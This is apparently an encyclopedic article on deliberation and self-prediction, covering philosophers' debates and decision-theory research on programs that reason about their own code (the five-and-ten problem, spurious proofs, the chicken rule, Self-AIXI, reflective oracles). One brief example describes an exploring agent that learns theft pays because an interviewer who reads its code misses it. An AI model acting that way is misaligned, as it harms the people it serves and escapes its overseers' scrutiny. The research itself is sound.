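Some people who have heard a forecast of their own decision can also meet Pereboom's condition. In Hieronymi's example, a friend tells a woman that she will adopt a child. The woman can believe the friend and still meet the condition, provided that she isn't certain and doesn't treat the adoption as settled while she thinks about the reasons. She would fail Cohen's stricter version, in which a rational deliberator has no belief about which option she will take. If she is completely certain, she fails Pereboom's version too. Hieronymi thinks the woman could still decide in that case, so Hieronymi and Pereboom do disagree about it.

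### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Kapitan and Pereboom both appeal to what the deliberator doesn't know, but Velleman's explanation of why people seem free to themselves would work even if they knew everything relevant. Fernandes illustrates Velleman's explanation with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat motivated to do each.

Velleman thinks that agents have a standing, perhaps unconscious, desire to know what they are doing, which gives them an extra motive to do whatever they expect to do. If Tamsin comes to believe that she will stay up, the extra motive may be enough to keep her up, and the same is true of going to bed. She knows this, so she can affirm either option "without risk of being wrong". Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom* and thinks people mistake it for metaphysical openness. Because Tamsin is entitled to affirm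 either option, it seems to her that either might happen.

Epistemic freedom has limits, since believing that she will go to bed won't get Tamsin there if she physically can't leave her armchair. But evidence about what she will do doesn't limit this freedom, just as similar evidence doesn't limit the freedom of Velleman's doctor, who is right whichever ward he names.

James Joyce and Jenann Ismael have a variant that doesn't need the standing desire. They think believing one has decided to go to bed *is* deciding to go to bed, much as saying "I promise" is making a promise.

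Fernandes argues that philosophers have confused these views with accounts based on ignorance. The two differ when a deliberator has a lot of evidence. Suppose someone reliable tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she believes it. On Velleman's view she can go on deliberating, because her freedom never depended on ignorance, but on an ignorance account she can't. The ignorance account that Fernandes prefers is fairly undemanding. Tamsin can assign a probability to going to bed, as long as her beliefs don't rule out either option.

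Fernandes earlier objected to Velleman that even if a belief would be justified once someone had it, this doesn't justify her in forming it. Her example is Tamsin's son Carlo, who has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he believes he will get. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed he would get a toy bear, he would be right. But this doesn't seem to justify him in forming the belief, even if he knows what his mother is doing.

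In another of her examples, Raamy knows he is so stubborn that he would swim across a river full of crocodiles if he came to believe that he would. But he is too frightened to form that belief, so swimming across doesn't seem to him like something he is free to do. Velleman could exclude such cases by adding that the agent must seem to herself to be *able* to form each belief. Fernandes replies that this apparent ability would then explain why people seem free, and the justification of the beliefs would add nothing to the explanation.

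These are good objections to Velleman's explanation of why people feel free, but they are weaker against his observation that a forecast can be well supported and still leave the decision to the person it is about. In her dissertation, Fernandes herself holds that a deliberator's beliefs must not settle how she will decide, but that her decision must settle what she will do. The second requirement preserves much of what is attractive in Velleman's view, because it treats the decision as fixing the act, and it doesn't require anyone to believe things without evidence.

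### Betty and the neuroscientists

Cohen tries to show that someone could satisfy all the conditions that deliberation-compatibilists have proposed and still be unable to deliberate rationally. In his example, Betty can press one of two buttons. The left one gives her $1,000, which would help her pay off her debts, and the right one gives the money to Oxfam, which she believes would use it to help people much worse off than she is.

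Betty also believes that a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly strengthen or weaken her selfish tendencies to make sure she decides to press the chosen button. They won't alter her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. She doesn't know how the coin landed.

| What the neuroscientists do | If she judges that she should give the money to Oxfam | If she judges that she should keep it |
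|---|---|---|
| Strengthen her selfish tendencies | Presses left and keeps the money | Presses left and keeps the money |
| Weaken her selfish tendencies | Presses right and gives it away | Presses right and gives it away |

Cohen thinks that Betty can't rationally deliberate about which button to press. His argument rests on the principle that a person can't rationally deliberate about whether to let an event happen if she believes that another agent will either cause or prevent it and that she can't influence which. In his example, Alex is watching billiards live on television, and the player is about to hit the cue ball either to the left, which will pocket one ball, or to the right, which will pocket another. Alex can't deliberate about which ball to allow into a pocket.

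Cohen then changes Betty's beliefs in stages. In the second case, she believes that neuroscientists programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training determined how she reasons. In the fourth, she believes only that determinism is true and that she had a normal upbringing. Cohen finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that if Betty can't rationally deliberate in the first, no determinist can.

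Cohen models this argument on one of Pereboom's arguments that nobody is morally responsible if determinism is true, and thinks that either both succeed or both fail. That would be awkward for Pereboom, who rejects Cohen's conclusion about deliberation.

Caruso replies that Betty can rationally deliberate in all four cases. Alex has no influence over the billiards, but Betty presses a button because she decides to press it, whatever made her decide. Caruso thinks deliberation requires only that the causes of an act pass through the person's agency and that the act result from her decision. Moral responsibility may require more control, so he can accept Pereboom's argument and still reject Cohen's. Cohen had anticipated that someone might exempt a person's own decisions from his principle. He called the exemption ad hoc, but didn't expect his opponents to agree.

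The exemption seems well motivated, because causes that bypass a person obviously differ from causes that work through her. But Caruso may be too quick to say that Betty can deliberate in the first case. As the table shows, her judgement makes no difference to which button she presses. If the neuroscientists strengthen her selfish tendencies, she will press the left button even if she concludes that she should press the right one. She is therefore in much the same position as the woman in the room. She believes that one of these two statements is false, but doesn't know which: "if I judge the left button best, I will press it" and "if I judge the right button best, I will press it".

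Betty satisfies Pereboom's efficacy condition only because it is about *normal* conditions, and she believes that hers aren't normal. Cohen also considers a version about actual conditions, which requires her to believe that she *might* do what she judges best. If "might" means "for all I know", Betty satisfies this version, but so does the woman in the room, since the door she picks might be the unlocked one. If "might" means something stronger, Betty doesn't satisfy this version.

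She does satisfy Kapitan's condition, because she would press whichever button she chose, and the condition doesn't require her choice to follow her judgement. So Cohen has found a gap in some of these accounts. One could fill it by adding that a rational deliberator must not believe that her judgement will make no difference to what she does. Betty and the woman in the room don't meet this requirement, but the millionaire does, because she suspects only that she may not act on her judgement.

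Ordinary determinism doesn't give people a reason to believe that their judgement makes no difference to what they do. The past determines what people do partly by determining what they judge best, and if Betty had judged differently, she would normally have acted differently. Cohen could reply that his fourth Betty's selfish tendencies also determine what she does, whatever she judges best. But that would be an extreme weakness of will, which determinism doesn't imply.

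It also matters little whether other people are among the causes. Cohen himself observes that learning that the neuroscientists were unconscious zombies would hardly make Betty able to deliberate. If the neuroscientists instead worked through her judgement, by making her think vividly about the people Oxfam would help, she would resemble Hieronymi's volunteer with the chip in her brain, who still has to think about what is good about walking. Betty might reasonably object to the interference, but she could deliberate.

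### Deciding without the ability to do otherwise

Chevarie-Cossette (2020) argues in *Sceptical Deliberations* that philosophers have focused on determinists when the harder case is the *leeway sceptic*, who believes that nobody can ever do anything other than what they actually do. Many determinists believe that they can do otherwise even though determinism is true. This belief may be reasonable even if it is mistaken, so they needn't be irrational when they deliberate. Leeway sceptics lack this belief, and Chevarie-Cossette argues that they can't deliberate entirely rationally.

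He begins by weakening the conditions on deliberation. James is deciding whether to walk to work by Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief that either street is clear, but assumes for practical purposes that both are. His deliberation is rational, so van Inwagen was wrong to require a belief that each option is possible. Pereboom was also wrong to require a belief that deliberation will be effective. James only needs to lack the beliefs that one of the options is impossible and that his deliberation will be ineffective.

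Chevarie-Cossette's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If a leeway sceptic can rationally deliberate about two options, she can rationally decide on one of them.
2. She can't rationally decide on either of them if she believes that there is one she cannot take, without knowing which.
3. A leeway sceptic who doesn't yet know what she will do believes exactly this.
4. So she can't rationally deliberate about them.

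He supports the second step by pointing out that it is odd to say "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". Decisions help people to plan, and a plan is no use to someone who thinks she can't carry it out, and little use if she thinks she probably can't. He compares Beau, who is choosing between two films and knows the cinema has stopped showing one of them, with Skye, a leeway sceptic who is choosing between a run and a swim.

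Skye has an advantage over Beau, as Chevarie-Cossette admits. Once she decides to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. But he thinks that for a moment, after she decides and before she predicts, she thinks she may well be unable to do what she has decided to do. This doubt can last much longer. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go, she must also suspect that she can't.

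But his point about planning seems to count in Skye's favour. Suppose Beau thinks each film is equally likely to be the one still showing. If he decides to see one, there is still only a 50% chance that he will see it. Before Skye decides, she may also think there is a 50% chance that she will run. But she might think there is a 95% chance that she will run *if she decides to*, and this is the probability that matters for a plan. Her doubts about visiting her mother are more troublesome, but they are doubts about whether she will keep to her decision, which anyone can have, as Vavova's marathon runner does.

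Chevarie-Cossette would reply that Skye now means by "I can run" only that she will run if she decides to. In that sense people can often do otherwise, so she would have to give up her scepticism. He thinks it would be ad hoc for her to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for responsibility. But she may have had a reason to distinguish them all along. She denies that she could do otherwise given exactly the same past and laws, while a planner wants to know what will happen if she decides one way or the other. If this means she is not a leeway sceptic in Chevarie-Cossette's sense, she can give up the name without changing how she deliberates. Chevarie-Cossette is sympathetic to leeway scepticism, and he expects his argument here to convince fewer people than his account of what deliberation is.

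### Is this openness merely epistemic?

These accounts may still seem a poor substitute for real openness. If determinism is true, someone who knew enough would see that the hiker has only one possible future. His sense that he could take either path would then reflect only his limited knowledge.

A person can't always deliberate about an outcome that is metaphysically open. Kapitan describes a man in a room with one door, which at 11 o'clock will either fly open or stay locked whatever he does. Suppose a genuinely random device controls the lock. Both outcomes are then metaphysically open, and the man may know that they are. He still can't deliberate about whether to open the door at 11, because the outcome doesn't depend on his choice. If the lock responded reliably to his choice, he could deliberate about it even in a deterministic world.

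Indeterminism between a person's judgement and her act would only make deliberation less useful, since she might judge the left-hand path best and then take the right-hand one. Indeterminism earlier on, affecting which considerations occur to her, would do less harm, but it is hard to see how it would help her work out which path to take.

Van Inwagen could say that when people deliberate, they do believe their choices are undetermined, whatever beliefs would be useful to them. Kapitan accepts that whether they do is largely an empirical question, perhaps one for experimental psychology. But even if most people believe this, it wouldn't follow that they need to believe it to deliberate.

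The openness that deliberation requires can therefore fairly be called "merely epistemic", but this is no objection to it. If anything is wrong with the label, it is that it doesn't cover the whole requirement. A deliberator also relies on her reasoning to affect what she does, and whether it does is a fact about the world. Suppose the routing agent's program always picked the route before reading the traffic counts, and the agent's later reasoning had no effect. The agent could be just as ignorant of its choice as before and could believe that it was deciding, but that belief would be false and its 60 seconds of reasoning would be wasted.

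The hiker's sense of freedom doesn't have to be an illusion either. In a similar example from Kapitan, a person choosing between an apple, an orange and a peach says that, as far as she can tell, she is free to eat any of them. Her experience justifies this claim, because nothing she is aware of settles which fruit she will choose. It wouldn't justify the claim that nothing at all settles it, but she doesn't need to know that to make a choice.

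## Programs that can prove what they will do

A program can have its own source code among its data, whereas a hiker at a fork in the path can't see what will cause his choice. If the program can also prove theorems, it may be able to prove which option it will take. In the early 2010s, a small group of researchers, several connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that some programs of this kind take the worse of two options because of what they can prove about themselves.

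### Choice as a computation

In *Good and Real*, the computer scientist Gary Drescher (2006) had already argued that a deterministic machine can make choices. He treats choosing as a mechanical process in which the machine examines what would be the case if it took one action or another, then selects an action according to its preferences. Clark's review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher's reply to people who say that no choice takes place if the outcome was fixed beforehand. Drescher says they might as well claim that a motor exerts no force because its turning was fixed beforehand.

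In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher described an agent in a computer-generated world with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The program determines everything that happens there, so the agent was never going to step left. But the agent still has to consider what would happen if it did, because considering this keeps it from falling.

Drescher's account therefore depends on statements about what would happen if the agent did something it won't do. He acknowledged that a fully convincing case would need a theory of this "would be-if" relation, which his talk did not provide. One obvious candidate is the "if … then" of formal logic, since a computer can search for proofs of such statements.

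### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show what can go wrong with this candidate. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program A, its surroundings are a program U, and each has access to the code of both. In outline, the programs are:

```
A:  look for proofs of statements of the form
       "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
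       where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5
```

The agent searches for a proof that the 5 is worth more. It takes the 5 only if it finds one, and otherwise takes the 10. If the search goes on for long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though the 5 is worth less.

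The explanation has two parts. First, in formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. If the agent doesn't take the 10, then "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is every other statement that begins "if A = 10". Logicians call such statements *vacuously* true.

The second part is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can express arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. One might expect a system like this to be able to prove, of any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it can do this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

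□(□P → P) → □P.

Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent's proof system can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search will find a proof of it. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent will return 5.
3. The universe will then return 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "A = 10" is false, which makes the second half of P vacuously true.
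5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The system has now proved □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. It has correctly proved that if it takes the 10 it will get nothing, but this is true only because it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More generally, a *spurious counterfactual* is a conclusion about the result of an untaken option that holds only because the agent can prove it will not take that option.

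The agent can also prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" by reading the code for U. This doesn't contradict P. The two statements together imply that the agent won't take the 10, which is correct.

The problem affects only agents that compare their options. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein considers an agent that acts as soon as it has proved that some action will bring it at least 7 dollars. It can't be led to take the 5, because it would first have to prove that taking the 5 brings at least 7 dollars, and that would be false if it then took the 5. An agent that takes a default option unless it can prove that another is better lacks this protection. The agent in the outline above works this way, with the 10 as its default.

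### Why more thinking does not help

Thinking for longer would not help this agent, as it often helps people, because the agent has made no mistake in its logic. P is true, and a sound system (one that proves only true statements) will never refute it. A longer search makes things worse, because an agent that gave up early would miss the spurious proof and take the 10 by default.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the outline is rather unfair to the agent, because only a proof in favour of the 5 has any effect. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what its options yield, starting with the shortest, and takes the option with the higher proven value. It will then take the 10, because it can quickly read the correct values from the code for U.

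But this depends on U being simple. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, imagines that U does a long calculation before paying out the 10. The genuine proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof doesn't need it and stays about the same length. An agent that checks short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, the same agent might take the 5 because of a spurious proof and be right by luck.

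In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives proofs from a separate program and acts on them only if they are valid. The program can still make the agent take the smaller sum by searching for a proof of a suitable self-fulfilling statement. Löb's theorem guarantees that this search will succeed. So whoever chooses which proofs to show an agent can control what it does, even if it accepts only valid ones. The dispatcher had a similar power over a routing agent that conforms to whatever forecast it hears.

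Uncertainty does not reliably solve the problem either, although no program can be completely sure that its hardware will work, and this might stop it from entirely ruling out taking the 10. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which an agent is confident that it will take the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong. It therefore expects the right-hand path to be terrible and goes left. The agent now has a definite expectation about each path, but its expectation about the right-hand path is based on what would happen if it were damaged, not on the path itself.

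### Defying proofs about oneself

The best-known remedy appears in Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which its developers designed for agents whose surroundings may contain copies or predictions of them. Slepnev says that the basic idea was Vladimir Nesov's and his own, and Benson-Tilsen, who later studied the remedy, credits Nesov with the crucial rule. The agent works in three steps:

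1. If the proof system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the system proves will follow if the agent takes it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Researchers call the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If the proof system is sound, it never triggers this step, so the agent never does something possibly harmful just because it has a proof that it won't. Suppose the system proved that the agent would not take the 10. The agent would then take the 10 at step 1, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The same argument applies to the 5.

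This also gets rid of the spurious payoffs. The system can prove "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the code for U. If it could also prove "if A = 10 then U = 0", it could prove that the agent won't take the 10, and the system never proves that. It therefore proves only the correct payoff for each option, and the agent takes the 10. Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, in which his agent takes one box and gets the million dollars.

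The argument in the last two paragraphs shows that the agent will take the 10, but the agent's own proof system can't reproduce it. If the system proved that the agent takes the 10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and the agent would then take the 5 at step 1. The argument assumes that the system is sound, and Gödel showed that no such system can prove its own soundness. A designer who trusts the system can therefore predict the agent's choice with certainty, but the agent can't, even though it has the same code. Slepnev describes this as keeping determinism just out of the formal system's reach.

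This agent would defy any proof of what it will do, so no such proof exists. It differs in this from a rebel, which does hear forecasts of its actions and makes them false.

Slepnev's agent can't be an ordinary program, though, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. He gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program will eventually stop. A real program has to stop searching at some point. And if it returns an answer, a complete record of its run amounts to a proof that it returns that answer, so the system can prove what the agent will do. The rule can only ensure that no such proof is short enough for the agent to find before it acts.

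### The only way to win

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether an agent could do without the rule if it searched for proofs in the right order. He makes several assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many actions and knows its own code and the universe's.
- The payoff depends only on which action the agent takes.
- For each action, the system can prove the true payoff. He calls such a universe *transparent*.
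- The proof system is sound, and the agent has an oracle that reports whether a statement is provable.
- For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, asks whether each one provably follows from the action, and records the first that does. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

He first shows that the recorded payoff for an action is always either the true one or the first one on the agent's list. Suppose the system can prove a false payoff for some action. It can also prove the true payoff, and since the two are incompatible, it can prove that the agent won't take that action. Every possible payoff for it then follows vacuously, including the first on the list.

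The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it checks first for each action. For example, if it first checks 5 for the five-dollar bill and 0 for the ten-dollar bill, it will take the 5. The system can prove that the agent won't take the 10, so the agent records 0 for the 10, which makes the 5 look better.

Suppose instead that the agent first checks, for every action, whether the system proves that it brings an infinite payoff. The system can prove this only if it also proves that the agent won't take that action. But the action would then look better than any with a finite payoff, so the agent would take it, or another that the system had ruled out in the same way. Either choice would contradict the system's soundness, so the system never proves that an action brings an infinite payoff, and the agent then records the true payoffs. If there is a best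 possible payoff, checking for that one first works just as well.

Benson-Tilsen proves that these are the only orders that guarantee the best available payoff to an agent that knows in advance only its actions and the possible payoffs. He calls the strategy analogous to Nesov's rule, since both make the agent take any action it proves it will not take.

His heading for this result, "Playing chicken is the only way to win", is a little broader than the theorem. Another order may work well in a particular problem. The theorem also doesn't cover agents of a different design, such as Fallenstein's agent for which 7 dollars is enough.

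### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen himself finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. Its design prevents it from knowing what it will do, when it could otherwise have known. The criticism seems fair, but the agent gives up only the ability to prove which option it will take. It can still prove what each option would bring, and it can still have good evidence about which one it will take.

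He also asks whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would delete the rule. Demski's *Understanding Trust* investigates a general form of this question, whether an agent with a given design would choose to keep that design, in which case the design "tiles".

Suppose Slepnev's agent must decide whether to keep the rule before it faces the five-and-ten problem. It can prove that a version of itself without the rule, built like the agent in the outline, would take the 5. It can't prove that the version with the rule would take the 10, because such a proof would trigger the rule. It therefore has a proven payoff for deleting the rule but none for keeping it, so step 2 of the algorithm can't continue. The agent doesn't choose to delete the rule, but it also can't work out why it should keep it, although its designer can.

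A third objection is that the rule can lead to bad choices, as an example of Benja Fallenstein's shows. In a version with dollars, option B always pays $5. Option A pays $10, unless the agent's proof system proves that the agent won't take A, in which case A pays nothing. A sound system never proves that about an agent that does take A, so any agent that takes A gets $10, even one that takes it without thinking.

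An agent that plays chicken takes B. The system can't assume its own soundness, so it can't rule out that it will prove something false and trigger the rule. Using Löb's theorem again, it can show that the agent would take A only in that case, where A yields 0. The system therefore proves "if I take A, I get 0", and the agent settles for 5.

This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because the system can't prove that A pays 10, so the example isn't transparent in his sense. But it shows that the rule hasn't supplied the missing theory of "would be-if". The rule removes one kind of spurious counterfactual by making the agent imagine that it acts because of a faulty proof, which is a strange way to imagine taking an option.

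### Probabilities and random exploration

All these agents either prove a statement or leave it undecided. A more realistic agent would assign probabilities to statements about its own behaviour. If it is certain that it won't take an option, it faces a division by zero instead of a spurious proof. Benson-Tilsen considers the probabilistic version of the rule, which is to take any action with probability zero. In one formal framework, however, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

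An agent can avoid being certain too early if it needn't believe every consequence of what it knows. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of every logical truth, so an agent that knew its own code would have to be certain of its own action. *Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, drops this requirement. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. For example, it could give a probability of about 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit of pi is 7, until it has calculated the digit.

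The method treats probabilities as prices at which traders can bet on statements. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent using this method can treat its own choice as uncertain while still working it out, even though its code already determines what it will choose.

This explains how the agent can be uncertain, but not why its expectations about each option should be sensible. If it has come to expect nothing from taking the 10, it will keep taking the 5 and never get the evidence that would correct that expectation.

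Demski and Garrabrant discuss *epsilon-exploration*, which forces the agent to collect such evidence. With some small probability ε, the agent ignores its reasoning and picks an action at random. If ε is 1% and the agent faces the five-and-ten problem 10,000 times, it will explore about 100 times and take the 10 in about 50 of those. It will find that the 10 pays 10 dollars every time.

The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. This is harder in a deterministic program, because its random numbers come from a seed and the agent must not be able to work out the next one. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration simply by having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This resembles Nesov's rule, but is probabilistic.

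Even so, exploration can mislead an agent, because the consequences of doing something unpredictably may be quite different from those of being the kind of agent that does it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. If the agent steals only when it happens to explore, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may excuse it as a freak event, and the agent will learn that stealing is profitable. If it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

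### How far this supports Levi and Ginet

Slepnev's agent shows that a program that knows its own code can, with the help of an oracle, meet Levi's requirement that every option be a serious possibility, because nothing it can prove rules out either option. The requirement had looked too strict for such a program. Benson-Tilsen's theorem shows that an agent of the type he studies can't be sure of choosing well without something like this arrangement. These results support Levi's weak thesis, although they come from people who were trying to solve an engineering problem.

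But it doesn't support the strong thesis, because the probabilistic designs need the agent to assign probabilities to its own options and keep them above zero.

The five-and-ten problem gives less support to Ginet's view that knowing what one will do makes deciding impossible. The agent's system can prove that the agent will take the $5 bill, and the agent still runs its procedure and returns an action. One could deny that this counts as a decision, but the fault the researchers wanted to fix was that the agent took the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill.

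The fault also depends on how the agent represents its options. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the 10 can ask what would happen if she took the 5. She may imagine something absurd, such as being blind, but she still sees that she would end up with less money. Similarly, Hieronymi's woman who is certain that she will marry her partner doesn't conclude that anything at all would follow if she didn't. The agent gets into trouble because it combines self-knowledge with an "if" that makes every statement about an untaken option true. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes the same combination in an agent that is merely sure of its action, and whose certainty can then be self-fulfilling. For anyone who shares Velleman's view of decisions, the agent that takes the 5 shows that a belief can be self-fulfilling and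 fully justified without being a good decision.

Demski and Garrabrant say they study the problem because it reveals a gap in our understanding of what it means to evaluate an action, not because they worry that future machines will fail by inferring their own actions. An ordinary engineer could avoid the problem by having the program calculate what U would return for *any* program that took the 10, without mentioning A. Benson-Tilsen notes that this would give correct answers in his setting, but he doesn't adopt it because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. Suppose a delivery company ran the same routing agent in fifty vans. An agent that compared the bridge and the tunnel without considering its own code could predict how long each crossing takes for one van, but it would overlook the fact that the other forty-nine vans were about to make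 the same choice.

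## Agents designed to predict their own actions

AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, considers every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program can express, but has no hypotheses about itself. Later researchers designed agents that predict their own actions and use these predictions when they choose. Such an agent learns about itself much as it learns about everything else, by observing what happens, including what it does, rather than by searching for proofs about its own code.

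### Self-AIXI

An agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is uncertain which policy it is running. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe it as having two *mixtures*, or weighted averages of hypotheses. One covers the policies it might be running:

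ζ = Σ ω(π) π,

where ω(π) is the agent's credence that it is running the policy π. The other, ξ, covers the environments it might be in. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, a policy gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions accurately. Similarly, an environment gains weight when it predicts the agent's observations. To choose, the agent works out how much reward it can expect if it takes an action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action for which this is highest.

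For example, suppose the tunnel leads to a junction where the van can take a fast toll road, worth 10, or a slow free road, worth 4. The bridge leads straight to the customer and is worth 7. AIXI plans the whole journey, including taking the toll road, so it chooses the tunnel. Self-AIXI predicts what it would do at the junction. If its credence that it would take the toll road is 0.3, the tunnel is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so Self-AIXI takes the bridge. If its credence is 0.9, the tunnel is worth 9.4, so Self-AIXI takes the tunnel.

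The Pierre who betrayed a secret early to avoid a worse betrayal later reasoned like this. But Self-AIXI can become less pessimistic. Its past behaviour shows that it takes whichever action it expects to be best, so it gives more weight to policies that do this and comes to expect that it would choose sensibly at the junction too. Looking one step ahead then works like looking two steps ahead, because the agent expects to look one step ahead again at the next step, and so on.

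The predictions that guide Self-AIXI's choice are about its *later* actions. Even Levi allows predictions of this kind. Self-AIXI also has credences about what it is about to do, but they don't affect how it ranks its options.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually chooses as well as AIXI if certain assumptions hold. One assumption is that the mixture ζ gives some weight to the policy the agent is running, a condition game theorists call a *grain of truth*. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Catt and colleagues did not prove that ζ meets this condition. The condition is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on ζ. If the designers add the missing policy, ζ changes, so the agent may choose differently, and its new policy may also be missing.

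### Reflective oracles

A program can't always calculate what it will do, because it might use the answer to do something else. In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a hypothetical device, the *reflective oracle*, that avoids this problem. It answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle itself, whereas Slepnev's halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs. Each question is whether the probability that a program M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p, no if it is lower, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

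A program could query an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. When x is less than 1/2, this probability is more than 1/2, so the oracle should always answer yes (x = 1). When x is more than 1/2, the oracle should always answer no (x = 0). The only consistent value is x = 1/2, because the program's probability of outputting 1 is then exactly 1/2 and the oracle can answer at random.

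This program behaves like Askell's rebel, Bob, except that it gets only a yes or a no, while Bob sees a number and can always defy it. The program can't make "exactly 1/2" false by doing the opposite of a coin toss, because each outcome still has a probability of 1/2.

Because of the coin toss, however, two copies of the program can output different digits. In the formal definition, the oracle's answers are independent of each other, so the same query can return yes for one copy and no for the other. Someone who knows the code and the input therefore can't predict the digit, even if they keep the prediction secret. The theory keeps self-prediction consistent by giving up determinism in the cases where self-reference would lead to a contradiction.

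In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) used reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains a grain of truth. The class includes every computable policy, as well as the best policies for agents who know only that the other players' policies come from the same class. They then constructed a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which answered the question that Catt and colleagues had left open.

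### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about its surroundings from its own actions. This is a mistake if those surroundings include other copies of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI (2025) uses a single mixture to predict both actions and observations. But according to Meulemans and colleagues, if the mixture contains only the hypotheses that AIXI considers, it leaves out the agent's own behaviour, and the agent fails to learn some sequences.

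Meulemans and colleagues developed a similar agent and gave it an oracle. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent itself and any other agents. The agent updates its credences when it acts as well as when it observes something. If λ is a universe, h the history so far and a an action, the rule for actions is

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Here w is the agent's credence in the universe, λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in that universe, and ρ(a | h) is an option-credence, the agent's overall credence that it will take the action. Before acting, the agent considers each action and works out what it would believe, and how much reward it would expect, if it learned that it had taken that action. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

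Suppose the routing agent thinks it is in one of three deterministic universes:

| Universe | Credence | What the agent does there | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Takes the bridge | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | Takes the tunnel | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Takes the tunnel | 0.3 |

If it takes the bridge, it must be in universe 1, so it expects 0.6. If it takes the tunnel, it must be in universe 2 or 3, so it expects (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.7. It therefore takes the tunnel, which rules out universe 1. It will learn from the journey whether it is in universe 2 or 3.

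Meulemans and colleagues say that agents like this act as if their actions decided which universe they live in, even though that universe is predetermined. The routing agent cannot turn universe 1 into universe 2. But while it is uncertain which policy it has, both routes are possible for it, because it takes each one in some universe it might be in. Kapitan's hiker has the same kind of openness at the fork in the path.

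The agent's reasoning plays a part in its choice, although the phrase "as if" might suggest that the agent only discovers what it was going to do anyway. By contrast, when a sleepy passenger looks up at the tunnel entrance and discovers which route the van is taking, the passenger's reasoning has played no part in the choice. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true universe depends on the agent's planning method and its initial credences, so changing either could have changed what happened. The agent therefore has the efficacy that deliberation requires, as well as the openness.

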